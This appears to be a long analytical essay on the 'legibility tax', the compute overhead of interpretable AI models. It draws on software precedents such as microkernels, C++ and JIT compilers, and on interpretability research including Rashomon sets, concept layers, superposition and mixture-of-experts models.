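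Many readers took this as a defeat for modular design. Adrian Cockcroft, who had long advised companies on cloud systems, thought they had missed the point. The first version was quick to build, which he saw as a good reason to start that way and optimise later. The break-even rule supports his view, since a k of 10 matters little during a trial but a great deal once the system has to check thousands of streams. The Stack also questioned whether the result was a single program or one large microservice, since the rest of Prime Video stayed as it was.

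A more recent case is less favorable to microservices. *From Microservices to Modular Monolith* (2026) describes how Ridecell, which sells software that assigns jobs to field workers, merged two services into one program and moved a third into an older system. By the company's own figures, processor and memory use fell by 60 to 70%, which puts k between about 2.5 and 3.3, and the typical response time fell from 600 milliseconds to 200. The worst-case run of its matching algorithm dropped from 60 minutes to 5, but the engineers also redesigned the algorithm, so not all of that improvement came from the merger.

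The separation had done little to help Ridecell's two to five engineers understand the system. Two services kept their own tables of jobs, which were sometimes inconsistent, and most new features required changes to both services. The company rejected this overhead, which had made its system harder to follow, but kept the kind of modularity that Parnas recommended, with enforced boundaries between the new program's modules. *A Consolidated Deployment Edition of a Microservice Core-Banking Platform* (2026) describes a banking system that customers can get either as separate services or with the same services combined into three larger programs. Here too, combining the services doesn't change how the code is divided.

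These reversals do not show that companies in general have become less tolerant of overhead. Nuthalapati reports that the software company Atlassian went from about 15 microservices in 2016 to more than 1,300, and that Netflix runs over a thousand. Both have many teams that want to release work independently. Companies usually return to single programs because of cost, complexity, scaling trouble, performance or a poor fit with the organisation. The Pragmatic Engineer, a software industry newsletter, connects the renewed interest in single programs with slower growth, since companies that are hardly hiring have less need to prepare for hundreds of new engineers. Scarce memory and expensive chips could have the same effect, but neither Ridecell nor Nuthalapati mentions them as a motive.

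### Leike on markets and research

Leike's doubts about a 10% tax rest on how customers choose between AI models. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, he imagines several companies with equally capable models. If one company gives up some performance to make its model better aligned, customers who care about that performance will go elsewhere. Many customers use the model through their own software and can easily switch suppliers, so a company that charges 10% more could lose a lot of them in the long run. This assumes that no common standard requires the company's rivals to take on the same overhead.

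Leike's example was DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator. It launched with stricter safety measures than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and these blocked some legitimate uses. Both competitors attracted more users. Leike conceded that this was only a correlation, because the products differed in several other ways. The example also involves blocked pictures, which may annoy users more than a slightly higher price would.

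Leike applied the 10% figure to the cost of running a model and worried less about costs that a developer pays once. He guessed that aligning InstructGPT had cost roughly 5 to 20% as much as developing GPT-3, but most of that work would have been the same for a model ten times larger. The time alignment took mattered more, since each day of delay loses revenue even for a company without rivals. OpenAI needed about nine months to align GPT-3 and could later do a similar job in three. This suggests that a legibility tool that developers build once and use on every model is much easier to justify than extra computation in every answer.

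A 10% overhead may not be too much, since customers often pay far larger premiums. When OpenAI began selling access to GPT-4 in 2023, it charged 15 times as much for input text as for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and plenty of developers paid because GPT-4 gave better answers. For years companies also paid Red Hat for its version of Linux because they wanted support and certification. They could have used CentOS, built from the same source code, for free.

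GPT-4's customers paid a premium for performance, which a legible model may lack, so their behaviour supports Leike. Red Hat's customers paid for assurance, and a hospital or a bank might pay for a model it can check for a similar reason. Somebody who wants help planning a holiday probably would not. A 10% limit is therefore plausible for a general-purpose model that sells mainly on price and quality, but too strict for buyers with their own reasons to want an explanation.

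The limit also depends on what share of the price covers computation. If computation makes up 40% of what the customer pays, a 10% tax on it raises the price by 4%, and a k of 2 raises the price by 40%. A developer with a comfortable profit margin could absorb the 4% increase without telling anyone, but it could hardly do the same with the 40% increase unless its rivals' models were noticeably worse.

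Leike thought that a much larger tax might be acceptable for automated alignment research, in which AI systems would work on making later ones safe. Such systems do not have to win customers, and he argued that their developers should share the results freely. In one of the two cases he considered, each new generation of AI needs a fixed amount of alignment work. If that work would cost 1% of the new system's development without any tax, a 1,000% tax, or a k of 11, raises it to only 11%.

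The same arithmetic limits his suggestion that even a factor of 100 could be acceptable. With a k of 100, work that would have cost 1% of the development budget costs the entire budget. To stay at 10% of the budget, it would have to start at 0.1%. Leike pointed out that the tax can also compound if each generation of models has a higher performance tax than the one before.

In Leike's other case, researchers need to find a solution only once, and it then works for every later system. The size of the tax hardly matters if the total stays below what humanity can raise in time. If that limit is $100 billion and k is 100, research that would cost $500 million untaxed is affordable at $50 billion, but research that would cost $2 billion untaxed is not, because it comes to $200 billion. Time is also a constraint, since a model that needs 100 times the computation may take longer to reach an answer.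 Leike warned that if alignment research fell behind AI's capabilities, developers would have to slow down or pause, which he expected to be very difficult to coordinate.

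## The view that engineering can remove most of the tax

FORTRAN avoided the overhead of earlier automatic programming systems because it had a good compiler. Other overheads that seemed inherent in an idea came from faults in its first implementation, and engineers later removed them. If the legibility tax is high mainly because few people have worked on legible AI for long, its present size is a poor guide to its eventual size.

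### Microkernels

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the machine. The Linux kernel contains nearly every basic service, including the file system and the drivers that operate devices, so a bug in one driver can crash the whole computer. A microkernel keeps only a few basic functions and leaves the rest to separate programs, which makes the system more modular and confines most faults to the program they occur in.

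These programs have to send each other messages. In the early 1990s a short message typically took about 100 microseconds, according to *L4 Microkernels* (Heiser and Elphinstone, 2016). That is 5,000 cycles on a 50 MHz processor. Developers of Mach, the best-known microkernel, and of similar systems began moving services back into the kernel, and many researchers concluded that microkernels were inherently slow.

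In *Improving IPC by Kernel Design*, Liedtke (1993) first calculated the least time a message could take. Switching from one program to another needed at least 20 machine instructions, which took 172 cycles including unavoidable memory delays. He aimed for 350 cycles and reached 250, or 5 microseconds. His short messages were 22 times faster than Mach's, and his 4-kilobyte messages were 3 times faster.

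Tuning the existing code had achieved little, so Liedtke rewrote the message system from scratch. Most microkernels copied each message twice, first into the kernel's memory and then into the recipient's. His kernel needed only one copy because it briefly mapped the recipient's memory to a place where it could write directly. He stressed that the gain came from many such changes together.

In *On µ-Kernel Construction*, Liedtke (1995) found that a simple call to Mach's kernel took 900 cycles, of which the processor needed only 107 to enter and leave the kernel. The other 800 or so came from Mach's implementation, and his own kernel could do the same job with only 15 cycles beyond the 107. This is strong evidence for the engineering view because it separates the overhead that the abstraction requires from the overhead that one implementation adds.

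Faster messages also made whole systems faster. *The Performance of µ-Kernel-Based Systems* (Härtig, Hohmuth and colleagues, 1997) compared Linux running on L4, Liedtke's new microkernel, with ordinary Linux and with a version that ran on Mach. On a mix of typical jobs, Linux on Mach was 49% slower than ordinary Linux, or 29% slower when Linux ran inside the Mach kernel without isolation. Linux on L4 was only 8.3% slower, so k fell from about 1.5 to 1.08. The shortest request to the system still took 2.4 times as many cycles on L4 as in ordinary Linux.

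Liedtke wrote the first L4 entirely in assembly language, so fast communication between readable modules depended on code that few people could read. Later versions in C and C++ were slower until their developers rewrote the busiest part in assembly. The team behind seL4, a descendant of L4, couldn't do this because they wanted to prove their kernel correct and their proof tools handled only C. They were willing to lose up to 10% of message speed. After they carefully hand-tuned the C code, their messages were about 10% faster than the fastest that Heiser and Elphinstone had measured on the same processor, partly because compilers had improved and seL4's design was simpler.

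Linux ran as one large program in the 1997 test, so the test measured the overhead of a single boundary. In *Fast, Secure, Adaptable*, Heiser, Velickovic and colleagues (2025) tested a much finer division. Their system, LionsOS, passes each network packet through several isolated modules, yet on one processor core it used less than half the processor time Linux needed for the same traffic. They attribute this result to the simplicity of the modules. Simulating messages with no overhead made little further difference.

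LionsOS is for embedded systems, such as those in cars and medical devices, whose designers know in advance which components they need. Linux has to suit almost any computer, which probably accounts for some of its extra work. Haibo Chen and colleagues, who were building a general-purpose microkernel system for devices such as smartphones, concluded in 2024 that boundaries between components still added too much overhead, and moved services back into the kernel.

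### Zero overhead in C++

C++ has a zero-overhead principle, which its designer, Stroustrup (2024), puts in its simplest form in *We need better performance testing* as "What you don't use, you don't pay for." He adds that a programmer who does use a library feature should be unable to write anything more efficient with the language's lower-level features.

A feature can obey the principle and still take time. Suppose a drawing program keeps a list of shapes and tells each one to draw itself. The programmer writes a single instruction, and the running program looks up in a table whether to call the code for a circle or a square. C++ calls this a virtual function. Driesen and Hölzle (1996), in *The Direct Cost of Virtual Function Calls in C++*, simulated large C++ programs with and without the time taken by these lookups:

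| Version of the programs | Median share of time | Median k | Highest share of time | Highest k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 5.2% | 1.05 | 29% | 1.41 |
| Every function made virtual | 13.7% | 1.16 | 47% | 1.89 |

These figures leave out some further overhead, because a compiler can't optimise across a call if it doesn't know which code will run. But a programmer who needed the same flexibility without virtual functions would have to write some kind of lookup by hand. The principle compares C++ with that handwritten code, and by this standard the overhead may well be zero.

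Stroustrup worries that the C++ committee no longer applies the principle strictly enough. He wants measurements for each new feature and tells the committee to "never just assume that optimizations will emerge over time". For example, checking that a program never reads past the end of a list prevents serious errors but slows the program down. Around 1985, he hoped that hardware would soon make such checks fast, but nearly forty years later he was still waiting for that hardware to become mainstream.

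### JavaScript sped up, and Python mostly did not

JavaScript, the language of web pages, does not require programmers to say what kind of data a variable holds. The expression a + b may add two numbers or join two pieces of text, and an interpreter must check which every time it reaches the expression. A just-in-time compiler avoids most of this work by translating parts of the program into machine code while the program runs, when it can observe the data.

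*Trace-based Just-in-Time Type Specialization for Dynamic Languages* (Gal, Eich and colleagues, 2009) describes such a compiler for the Firefox browser. The program starts in the interpreter, which counts how often each loop repeats. Once a loop starts repeating, the system records the operations in one pass through it and the type of every value. It then compiles that path into machine code that works only for those types, with checks called guards wherever execution could differ from the recording. If a variable that had always held a whole number now holds text, a guard fails and the interpreter takes over. If a guard fails often, the system also compiles the path the program takes after the failure.

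For one line of a program that finds prime numbers, the compiler produced 17 machine instructions, while the interpreter would have executed more than 100. Many benchmark programs ran 2 to 20 times faster without any changes to their code.

Ordinary use gains less from generating machine code while a program runs. Since 2019, V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome, has had a mode that never does this. In that mode, a benchmark of typical web applications ran about 40% slower, and roughly half of the loss came from a slow substitute for the engine's text-matching code. A set of programming tools did 80% worse, but a simulated YouTube session slowed by only 6%.

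In his SIGARCH article, Berger estimated that Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and others had spent "probably millions of developer hours" making JavaScript this fast, after decades of academic research. Browser makers also had an unusual advantage, because JavaScript developed inside the browser and did not have to work with older code.

Python had no such advantage. Its standard implementation gained a just-in-time compiler in version 3.13, but *Python 3.15's JIT is now back on track* (Jin, 2026) reports that programs often ran slower with it. The team working on Python's speed lost its main sponsor in 2025, and volunteers continued the work. The forum thread *Community perspectives on the JIT* gives average gains for version 3.15 of 8 to 9% on Linux and 12 to 13% on a Mac, and one of the compiler's developers suggested 20% as a realistic target.

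Python code can run much faster than that in other implementations. One of them, PyPy, was 50 to 90% faster than standard Python on the same set of tests. *Python performance and the new CPython JIT* reports a speedup of about 20 times with PyPy on a small calculation written purely in Python, and about 40 times with GraalPy. Standard Python became only 30% faster on that calculation between versions 3.9 and 3.13.

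The main obstacle is the connection between Python and C. Libraries such as NumPy rely on standard Python's internals, for example that an object never moves in memory. Programmers also count on Python to free an object as soon as nothing refers to it, and freeing it can run other code that the compiler can't predict. PyPy changed these internals, so it has to imitate the old ones for C libraries. One contributor to the thread found that a program built around a fast arithmetic library ran five times slower in PyPy than in standard Python.

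That connection to C was also a large part of why Python became popular. Engineers knew how to remove much of the overhead, but doing so would have broken the libraries that people used Python for. Overhead may be easiest to remove before other people have built on a design, so AI developers who want legible models have a reason to do the engineering early.

### What could translate a neural network

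In C++ and JavaScript, people read one version of a program and the machine runs a translation of it. (Liedtke's case is a little different, because he kept the division into modules and rewrote the code that connects them.) People can trust the readable version only if the translation preserves the program's meaning. For seL4, researchers proved that the finished machine code means the same as the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

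Neural networks normally have no readable source code. Google DeepMind's Tracr, a research tool from 2023, can turn small readable programs into the weights of a transformer, the standard design for language models. But a person has to write the program first, and nobody knows how to write one that answers questions as well as a language model.

Researchers can also try to translate in the other direction, from trained weights to something readable. Sparse autoencoders do part of this, but the one OpenAI tried on GPT-4 made the model's predictions noticeably worse, and programmers would reject a compiler that changed their programs' results that much.

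A third arrangement, modeled on JavaScript's guards, would not need an exact translation. A readable model could answer the questions it handles well and pass the rest to an opaque one. The guard would be hard to build. JavaScript's compiler can check a value's type with a comparison or two, but the obvious way to check that a readable model gives the same answer as an opaque one is to run both. The questions passed on would also tend to be the hard ones, for which people may most want an explanation.

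### Rudin and the Rashomon set

No translator is needed if people can read the model that runs. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued for using such models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. For structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages, incomes and past convictions, she saw little difference in accuracy between complex models and much simpler ones when the data was well prepared.

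Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its formula is secret and may draw on more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin and her colleagues wrote a program that searches for the most accurate short list of rules. From records in Broward County, Florida, it produced three rules, which predict a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. The rules were about as accurate as COMPAS.

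Rudin explained such results with the Rashomon set, the collection of all models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. The statistician Leo Breiman had borrowed the name from Akira Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event. If F is the class of models under consideration, L(f) is the error of model f, and L* is the lowest error in the class, the set is

R(ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L* + ε},

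where ε is the loss of accuracy the user is willing to ignore. When this set is large and varied, Rudin argued, it is likely to contain a model that people can understand.

The Rashomon set is large partly because data are limited. With 1,000 test cases and an accuracy of 70%, the margin of error is nearly 3 percentage points either way, so many different models are effectively tied. With a million cases, the margin is less than 0.1 points, and far fewer models are tied. Lesia Semenova, Rudin and colleagues argued in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts with Noise* (2023) that noisier data also tend to produce larger Rashomon sets. For example, whether a person will be arrested in two years depends on many things that no record contains, and a complex model can't predict those any better than a simple one.

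A large set of accurate models may still contain no readable one. In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020), Gintare Karolina Dziugaite, Shai Ben-David and Daniel Roy treated interpretability as a restriction on which models a learning program may choose. Accuracy falls if the restriction excludes every good model. If some good ones remain, accuracy may not fall, and with little data it can even improve, because the program is less likely to mistake chance patterns for real ones. Rudin's claim should therefore be tested for each kind of task.

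She acknowledged that interpretable models can take more computation and expert effort to build. Developers do this extra work only once, and a list of three rules then takes almost no computation to run.

### Images and language

An image has no columns for things like age or income, so a model has to find its own features. Chaofan Chen, Rudin and colleagues tried to make those features readable in *This Looks Like That* (2019). Their network identifies a bird by comparing parts of a photograph with typical parts it has learned, such as the head of a particular species. It was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same network without the comparisons. However, an ordinary opaque network still computes how alike two parts are. Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that compressing an image, a change people can hardly see, could alter the network's similarity scores.

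In 2025 Jon Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues applied the Rashomon set to networks of this kind. They kept the learned features fixed and calculated many nearly equally accurate ways of weighting the comparisons. A user who notices a comparison that relies on something irrelevant can remove that comparison and get another accurate model without retraining. The method finds alternatives only for the last step, so it does not show whether the rest of the network has an equally accurate readable version.

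Chung-En Sun and colleagues tested concept bottlenecks on language models in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025). A concept bottleneck makes a model express its input as a set of named concepts and base its answer on them. On tasks such as deciding whether a review is positive, their models were about as accurate as ordinary ones and sometimes more accurate. A handful of concepts may be enough for such tasks, but writing general text requires far more concepts than any list is likely to cover.

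Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) studied models of general text in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They work at Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, and they say that interpretability adds "a small, fixed scaling offset rather than a growing penalty". They trained models with and without a concept layer, using amounts of computation that varied a thousandfold, and their largest, Steerling-8B, performed fairly close to comparable opaque models. The layer sits between the main network and the final choice of words, so each concept's contribution to that choice can be calculated exactly. But a further channel carries whatever the named concepts miss, and the main network that detects the concepts is still a transformer.

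If the offset is a constant compute multiplier, k will be the same for large models as for small ones. But Madsen and colleagues describe it as a shift in scaling exponents, and some such shifts would make k grow. Suppose, for illustration, that an ordinary model's error falls in proportion to C^−0.050, where C is training computation, and a legible model's falls in proportion to C^−0.049. The ratio of the legible model's computation to the ordinary model's, at equal error, then rises by about 15% each time the ordinary model's computation grows a thousandfold. An increase that small would be hard to detect over a single thousandfold range, but the gap would keep widening as models grew.

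## The view that learned systems are too unlike software for the comparison

A C compiler does not become much less efficient as programs get longer, so a legibility tax that grew with model size would have no real counterpart in software. Broader differences also cast doubt on whether the software record is any guide to neural networks. Programmers needed readable code to finish their programs, the overhead rarely changed what the programs did, many buyers had spare computing power, and people had organized the programs around human concepts from the start.

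### Building without understanding

A programmer has to understand at least part of a program to write the next part. Developers can train, test and sell a neural network without anyone understanding how it works, so they have less reason of their own to accept the overhead of making it legible.

In the break-even rule, this lowers s, the share of labour costs that legibility saves. Suppose a software company spends $10 million on machines, $7 million on writing new code and $3 million on checking and repairs. If readable code halves both kinds of work, s is 0.5 and the company can accept a k of up to 1.5. If an AI developer has the same budget but legibility halves only the checking and repairs, s is 0.15 and the limit on k is 1.15.

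But developers do add structure to networks when it saves them money. Many large language models are now mixtures of experts. Each layer has many small sub-networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token (a word or piece of one). Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and uses eight at a time, so it processes each token with only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters. Developers adopted this design mainly for efficiency, as Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) note in *The Expert Strikes Back*.

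The whole model must still be kept in memory, because the tokens of a single text together use most of the experts. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, changed this by restricting all the tokens in a training document to a shared pool of experts. Different documents could use different pools, and nobody labelled the documents by subject. Someone who needs the model for one subject can then load only a quarter of the experts. On subject tests, this lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point, compared with 10 for a standard model with the same design.

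Wang and colleagues wanted to save memory, but their training method also made groups of experts correspond to subjects such as mathematics or code. Experts in the standard model corresponded more to things like prepositions and punctuation. So developers may have a reason to build modules even if they never intend to read them.

### The same job with different abilities

Slow software usually still gives the right answers, but constraining a network can change what it can do, and some abilities may suffer more than others. With all its experts loaded, EMO scored 42.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 42.4% for the standard model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, EMO scored 12.0% and the standard model 13.9%, a loss of about a seventh. The GSM8K gap could be partly chance, but EMO also did worse on these problems after a much shorter training run. *Mixture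 of Parrots* (2024) reports that experts in general improve memorisation more than reasoning.

Two models that predict text about equally well can still differ in accuracy on a specific task. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, trained models that can use only a limited number of features at each layer. One version had almost the same prediction error as an ordinary model (2.84 against 2.83), but it was less accurate on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage (26.4% against 29.3%). A version trained without certain extra penalties beat the ordinary model on both measures, so the lower accuracy was not inevitable.

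A single overhead factor hides such differences, but developers can apply Leike's conversion to each task separately. They might find a k of 1.1 for general knowledge and 2 for mathematics.

Software overhead sometimes changes what a program can do, too. The first version of Prime Video's stream checker could not handle the full load, and a braking system that responds a second late does not do its job. But a programmer can usually find such a problem by timing the program, and can often fix it with a faster machine. An AI developer has to test many abilities, may not think to test the one that got worse, and may find that extra computation does not restore it.

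### Computing power that is never spare

The inattention to efficiency that Larus described does little harm when a computer has power to spare. If a word processor leaves the machine idle 95% of the time, hardly anyone would benefit if it ran twice as fast. But an AI developer can nearly always use extra computation to improve the product, by training a larger model or sampling more answers to each question. Any computation it uses for legibility therefore leaves less for improving capability.

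How much capability a legible model gives up depends on how steeply performance rises with computation. Suppose again that a model's error falls in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is the computation used to train it. If k is 2, a legible model trained on the same budget performs like an ordinary model with half the computation, and its error is higher by a factor of 2^0.05, or about 1.035. If k is 10, the factor is 1.12. Many users would not notice a 3.5% increase in error, but the leading developers evidently think gains of about this size are worth the money, since they have repeatedly doubled their computation to get them.

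Whether a job leaves computing power to spare seems to depend more on whether it is routine or demanding than on whether it uses AI. A company whose model already sorts its invoices almost perfectly gains little from a more capable one, so when computation becomes cheaper it could spend the saving on legibility. In software, Google's engineers had plenty of other uses for their processors and wrote their most computationally demanding programs in C++.

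Graphics processors also have spare capacity, because their arithmetic units often sit idle while data arrives from memory. Mack and colleagues use this capacity to calculate each feature's direction from its index number as needed, instead of loading it from a huge stored table. Even so, they estimate that their larger models take 8 to 14 times as much compute to train as ordinary models of similar ability.

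### More features than dimensions

Programmers name the parts of a program, but the parts of a network may not match anything people have a name for. Researchers usually represent a feature, such as "this text is in French", as a direction in the space of a network's internal states, much as Young represented safe behaviour. If two directions are at right angles, researchers can measure the strength of one feature without picking up any of the other. But a space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other. Networks appear to represent more features than this by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition.

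*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) includes an example with three features in a plane, their directions 120 degrees apart: A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). The state is the sum of the active features' directions. To read a feature, the network multiplies the state by that feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, adds the results and replaces any negative total with zero.

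| Active features | State | Totals for A, B, C | Final readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The readings are exact when one feature is active and half the correct strength when two are. When all three are active, the state is the same as when none are, so no method of reading it could distinguish the two cases.

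In larger spaces, the directions can be almost at right angles. With 1,024 dimensions, Mack and colleagues can construct far more than 1,024 directions, no two of which overlap by more than 2/√1,024 + 1/1,024, or about 0.063, where 0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction. Every pair is within four degrees of a right angle. One active feature changes the reading of another by at most about 6.3% of the active feature's strength. Ten equally strong features could change it by up to about 63% of the strength of one, but usually by much less, because some of their effects cancel out.

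Storing features in shared numbers saves a lot of space if the features are rarely active together. Suppose a network has one number to store two independent features, each active 1% of the time. If it stores one and drops the other, its average squared error is 0.01. If it stores one as +1 and the other as −1, it is wrong only when both are active, and the error falls to 0.0002. Training reduces error, so it tends to produce the shared arrangement, which is harder for people to read.

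Shi and colleagues point out that a neuron can respond to several unrelated features without superposition. The features may be at right angles to one another but tilted relative to the neurons, in which case a researcher can rotate the axes and read each feature cleanly without enlarging the network. But if there are more features than dimensions, no rotation can remove all the overlap.

### The cost of giving each feature its own place

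Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, studied how many features a network can compute, which is far fewer than it can store. Their networks start with a set of true-or-false features and compute new ones, each of which is true when two particular original features are both true.

The simplest version of Adler and Shavit's proof is a counting argument. An architecture that can compute any list of m such pairs needs different parameters for each list, and identifying one list takes on the order of m log m bits. A layer with n neurons, each connected to n inputs, has n² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, m can be at most on the order of n²/log n. Adler and Shavit also designed a network that comes close to this limit.

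A layer of 10,000 neurons could compute about 7.5 million features, leaving out constant factors and using logarithms to base 2. With a separate neuron for each feature, it could compute only 10,000, so computing all 7.5 million would take 750 times as many neurons. If both the layer and its input became that much wider and every neuron remained connected to every input, the number of weights would rise more than 500,000-fold.

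The connections do not have to be so dense, however. The bound on parameters is the same whether or not features share neurons, and a neuron that checks one pair of inputs needs only two connections. The 7.5 million separate neurons would have 15 million weights in total, compared with 100 million in the original layer, though the network would also have to record where each connection goes. In principle, then, a separated network need not be much larger to store. But graphics processors are slow at such scattered connections, and Mack and colleagues cite an estimate that models with mostly zero weights take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train as dense ones.

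The theorem does not establish how many features a real model computes. It applies to architectures that can compute any list of pairs, and a network for one particular list may be much smaller. It also assumes that features are either true or false and that only a few are active at once, while real features can vary in strength.

### Weights that only interfere

Even if researchers found every feature, they would still have to work out how the features affect one another. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), at Anthropic, studied this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, using a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters. They approximated its least readable part with 4,096 more readable features, then wrote out the connections between the model's tokens, positions, features and outputs. There were about 331 million connections, over 100 times as many as the original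 parameters.

In the original model, all the direct connections pass through a channel of only 256 numbers, so they can't be set independently. For example, to complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the model has to predict E after IN, but the strongest direct connection from IN raises the score of "utions", which never follows IN in the training data. Other connections usually outweigh this one, but whenever it affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. Someone who tried to understand the model from its strongest connections would mistake this one for something the model had learned.

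Turner and colleagues then removed connections in order of how little they affected the output. Removing 70% raised the model's prediction error by only 0.01, from about 3.3. That still left 99 million connections, 34 times the number of original parameters. In a random sample, nearly half of the connections improved predictions on average, most of them only slightly. An estimated 2.4% of all the connections, about 8 million, provided 90% of the total benefit.

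These figures depend on the chosen features, and a better set might allow a much shorter description, but nobody has found one yet, even for a tiny model. With the current features, the readable version has far more parts than the opaque one, whereas a program's source code is normally shorter than the machine code a compiler makes from it.

### Whether experts match human concepts

Mixture-of-experts models might have less superposition because experts that the router does not select use no computing time. A network could therefore give more features their own neurons. Shi and colleagues traced this prediction to a 2022 report on toy models and knew of no direct test of it.

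Herbst and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or a piece of computer code, from the activity of one or a few neurons. In mixture-of-experts models, a single neuron inside an expert was often nearly sufficient, while dense models usually needed several. The advantage was larger in models that used a smaller share of their experts at a time. The comparison somewhat favours the experts, because each expert's classifier was given only tokens that the router had already sent to that expert.

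Whole experts are harder to match with concepts. Herbst and colleagues found that experts handle narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, rather than broad subjects. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes a "standing committee" of experts that the router uses whatever the subject.

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose a given expert and assigned each to one of about 50 groups by meaning. The 20 features would fall into one group if the expert had a single subject, and into about 16.6 if they were assigned at random. The average in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was 11.3, so an expert's features are only a little more alike than a random selection. The paper suggests two reasons. Unrelated topics seldom appear together, so one expert can handle several with little interference. Developers also train the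 router to use all the experts about equally, which can spread the tokens of a single document among many of them.

*SAE Interprets MoE* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported a more encouraging result for Qwen3-30B-A3B. It described the output of each of three layers in terms of about a million features, and found that 85 to 93% of the features each came mainly from one or two experts. Separate experts handled Java, web page code, geometry and arithmetic.

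These findings may be compatible. A million features divided among 128 experts is about 8,000 each, so a feature can belong to one expert even if that expert also handles many other subjects. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, found a similar pattern among neurons. The neurons that mattered most overlapped by 58 to 74% between two samples of text on the same subject, but by only 15 to 24% between different subjects. Many of these neurons were in experts that also handled other subjects.

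Experts can therefore help a researcher find where a model handles Java, but they are not modules in Parnas's sense, because nobody can yet study one and safely ignore the others. EMO suggests that training can bring the boundaries between experts closer to those between the subjects people recognize, with a modest tradeoff.

### Skill that people cannot put into words

DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which beat a Go champion in 2016, combined a search with a neural network, and people could follow only the search. It explored sequences of moves that anyone can replay on a board. The network estimated how promising each position was, drawing on a huge number of earlier games. AlphaGo's designers could have justified an estimate by showing a few likely continuations, but those would not have been the reason for it.

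Human experts also know more than they can explain. A strong Go player allowed to make only moves she can justify aloud will probably play worse. If much of a model's ability is similarly hard to explain, a legible version will lose some of it. Pressure to give reasons can also produce reasons that had nothing to do with the decision, which is why researchers test whether a model's explanations are faithful.

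The deepest difference from software may be that a conventional program can contain only what its programmers managed to state explicitly, even though they use tacit skill to write it. Tasks that nobody could state that way, such as recognising a face, mostly could not be automated before machine learning. The evidence from software therefore comes mainly from tasks for which a readable program was possible.

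People have ways of relying on skill they can't inspect. A hospital evaluates a radiologist by her training and how often she is wrong, without asking her to justify every judgment. A developer could evaluate an opaque network the same way and make the system around it legible. This method is less useful in rare or new situations, where neither the radiologist nor the network has a track record.

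### Parts that people can look up

People can isolate some of the structure in neural networks. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a language model made its verbs agree with their subjects. For questions that require going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, they found small sets of neurons that represented single steps, such as finding the state. Changing the activity of these neurons changed the model's answer.

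Large programs are not legible as a whole. The Linux kernel has more than 30 million lines of code, and someone who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need nearly three years to get through it. Old business systems can be even harder to understand, because the people who understood them have often left. If legibility meant that one person could understand everything, much commercial software would not be legible either.

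Programmers can usually look up the part they need. Someone who repairs a printer driver can find its source code in one place, read the names its developers chose and see which other parts of the system it calls. A researcher can find 100 neurons in a neural network that control verb agreement, but has no interface that shows what else those neurons do.

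## What interpretable architectures cost today

Since late 2025, several research groups have built language models with parts that people can interpret, and have measured or estimated the overhead this adds. One model has a readable layer just before the output. In another, almost every weight is zero, so each neuron has only a few connections to trace.

These architectures all modify the transformer. A transformer stores each token's internal state as a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on one token's state at a time. Both parts add their results to the state. After the last layer, the model uses the state to score every token in its vocabulary, and the scores determine how likely the model is to produce each one.

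### A readable layer before the output

Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs described in August 2026, adds a concept layer after its last transformer layer. Madsen and colleagues compiled a list of 33,732 named concepts, such as academic publishing, and had a smaller model label the training text with them. The concept layer learns a direction for each named concept. It also learns about 101,000 unnamed concepts to cover patterns that the list leaves out. For each token, it then writes the final state as a sum:

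state = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual.

The residual is what remains after the layer subtracts the concepts. The model calculates scores from this sum by multiplying and adding, so each score splits exactly into contributions from the three terms. If the word "bank" scores 10, for example, 5 points might come from named concepts, 4 from unnamed ones and 1 from the residual. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to any one prediction.

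Because the three terms always add up to the original state, the output still receives everything that the concepts miss. This probably explains much of why the design loses so little performance. Madsen and colleagues also tried a strict bottleneck, which discards the residual, on a smaller model. It scored about 31% on HellaSwag, a test in which guessing would score 25%, compared with 36% for the same model with a residual. They kept the residual but randomly dropped part of it during training so that the model would rely on it less. In the finished base model, named and unnamed concepts together account for about 88% of the total size of the scores, so the share that people can read by name is smaller.

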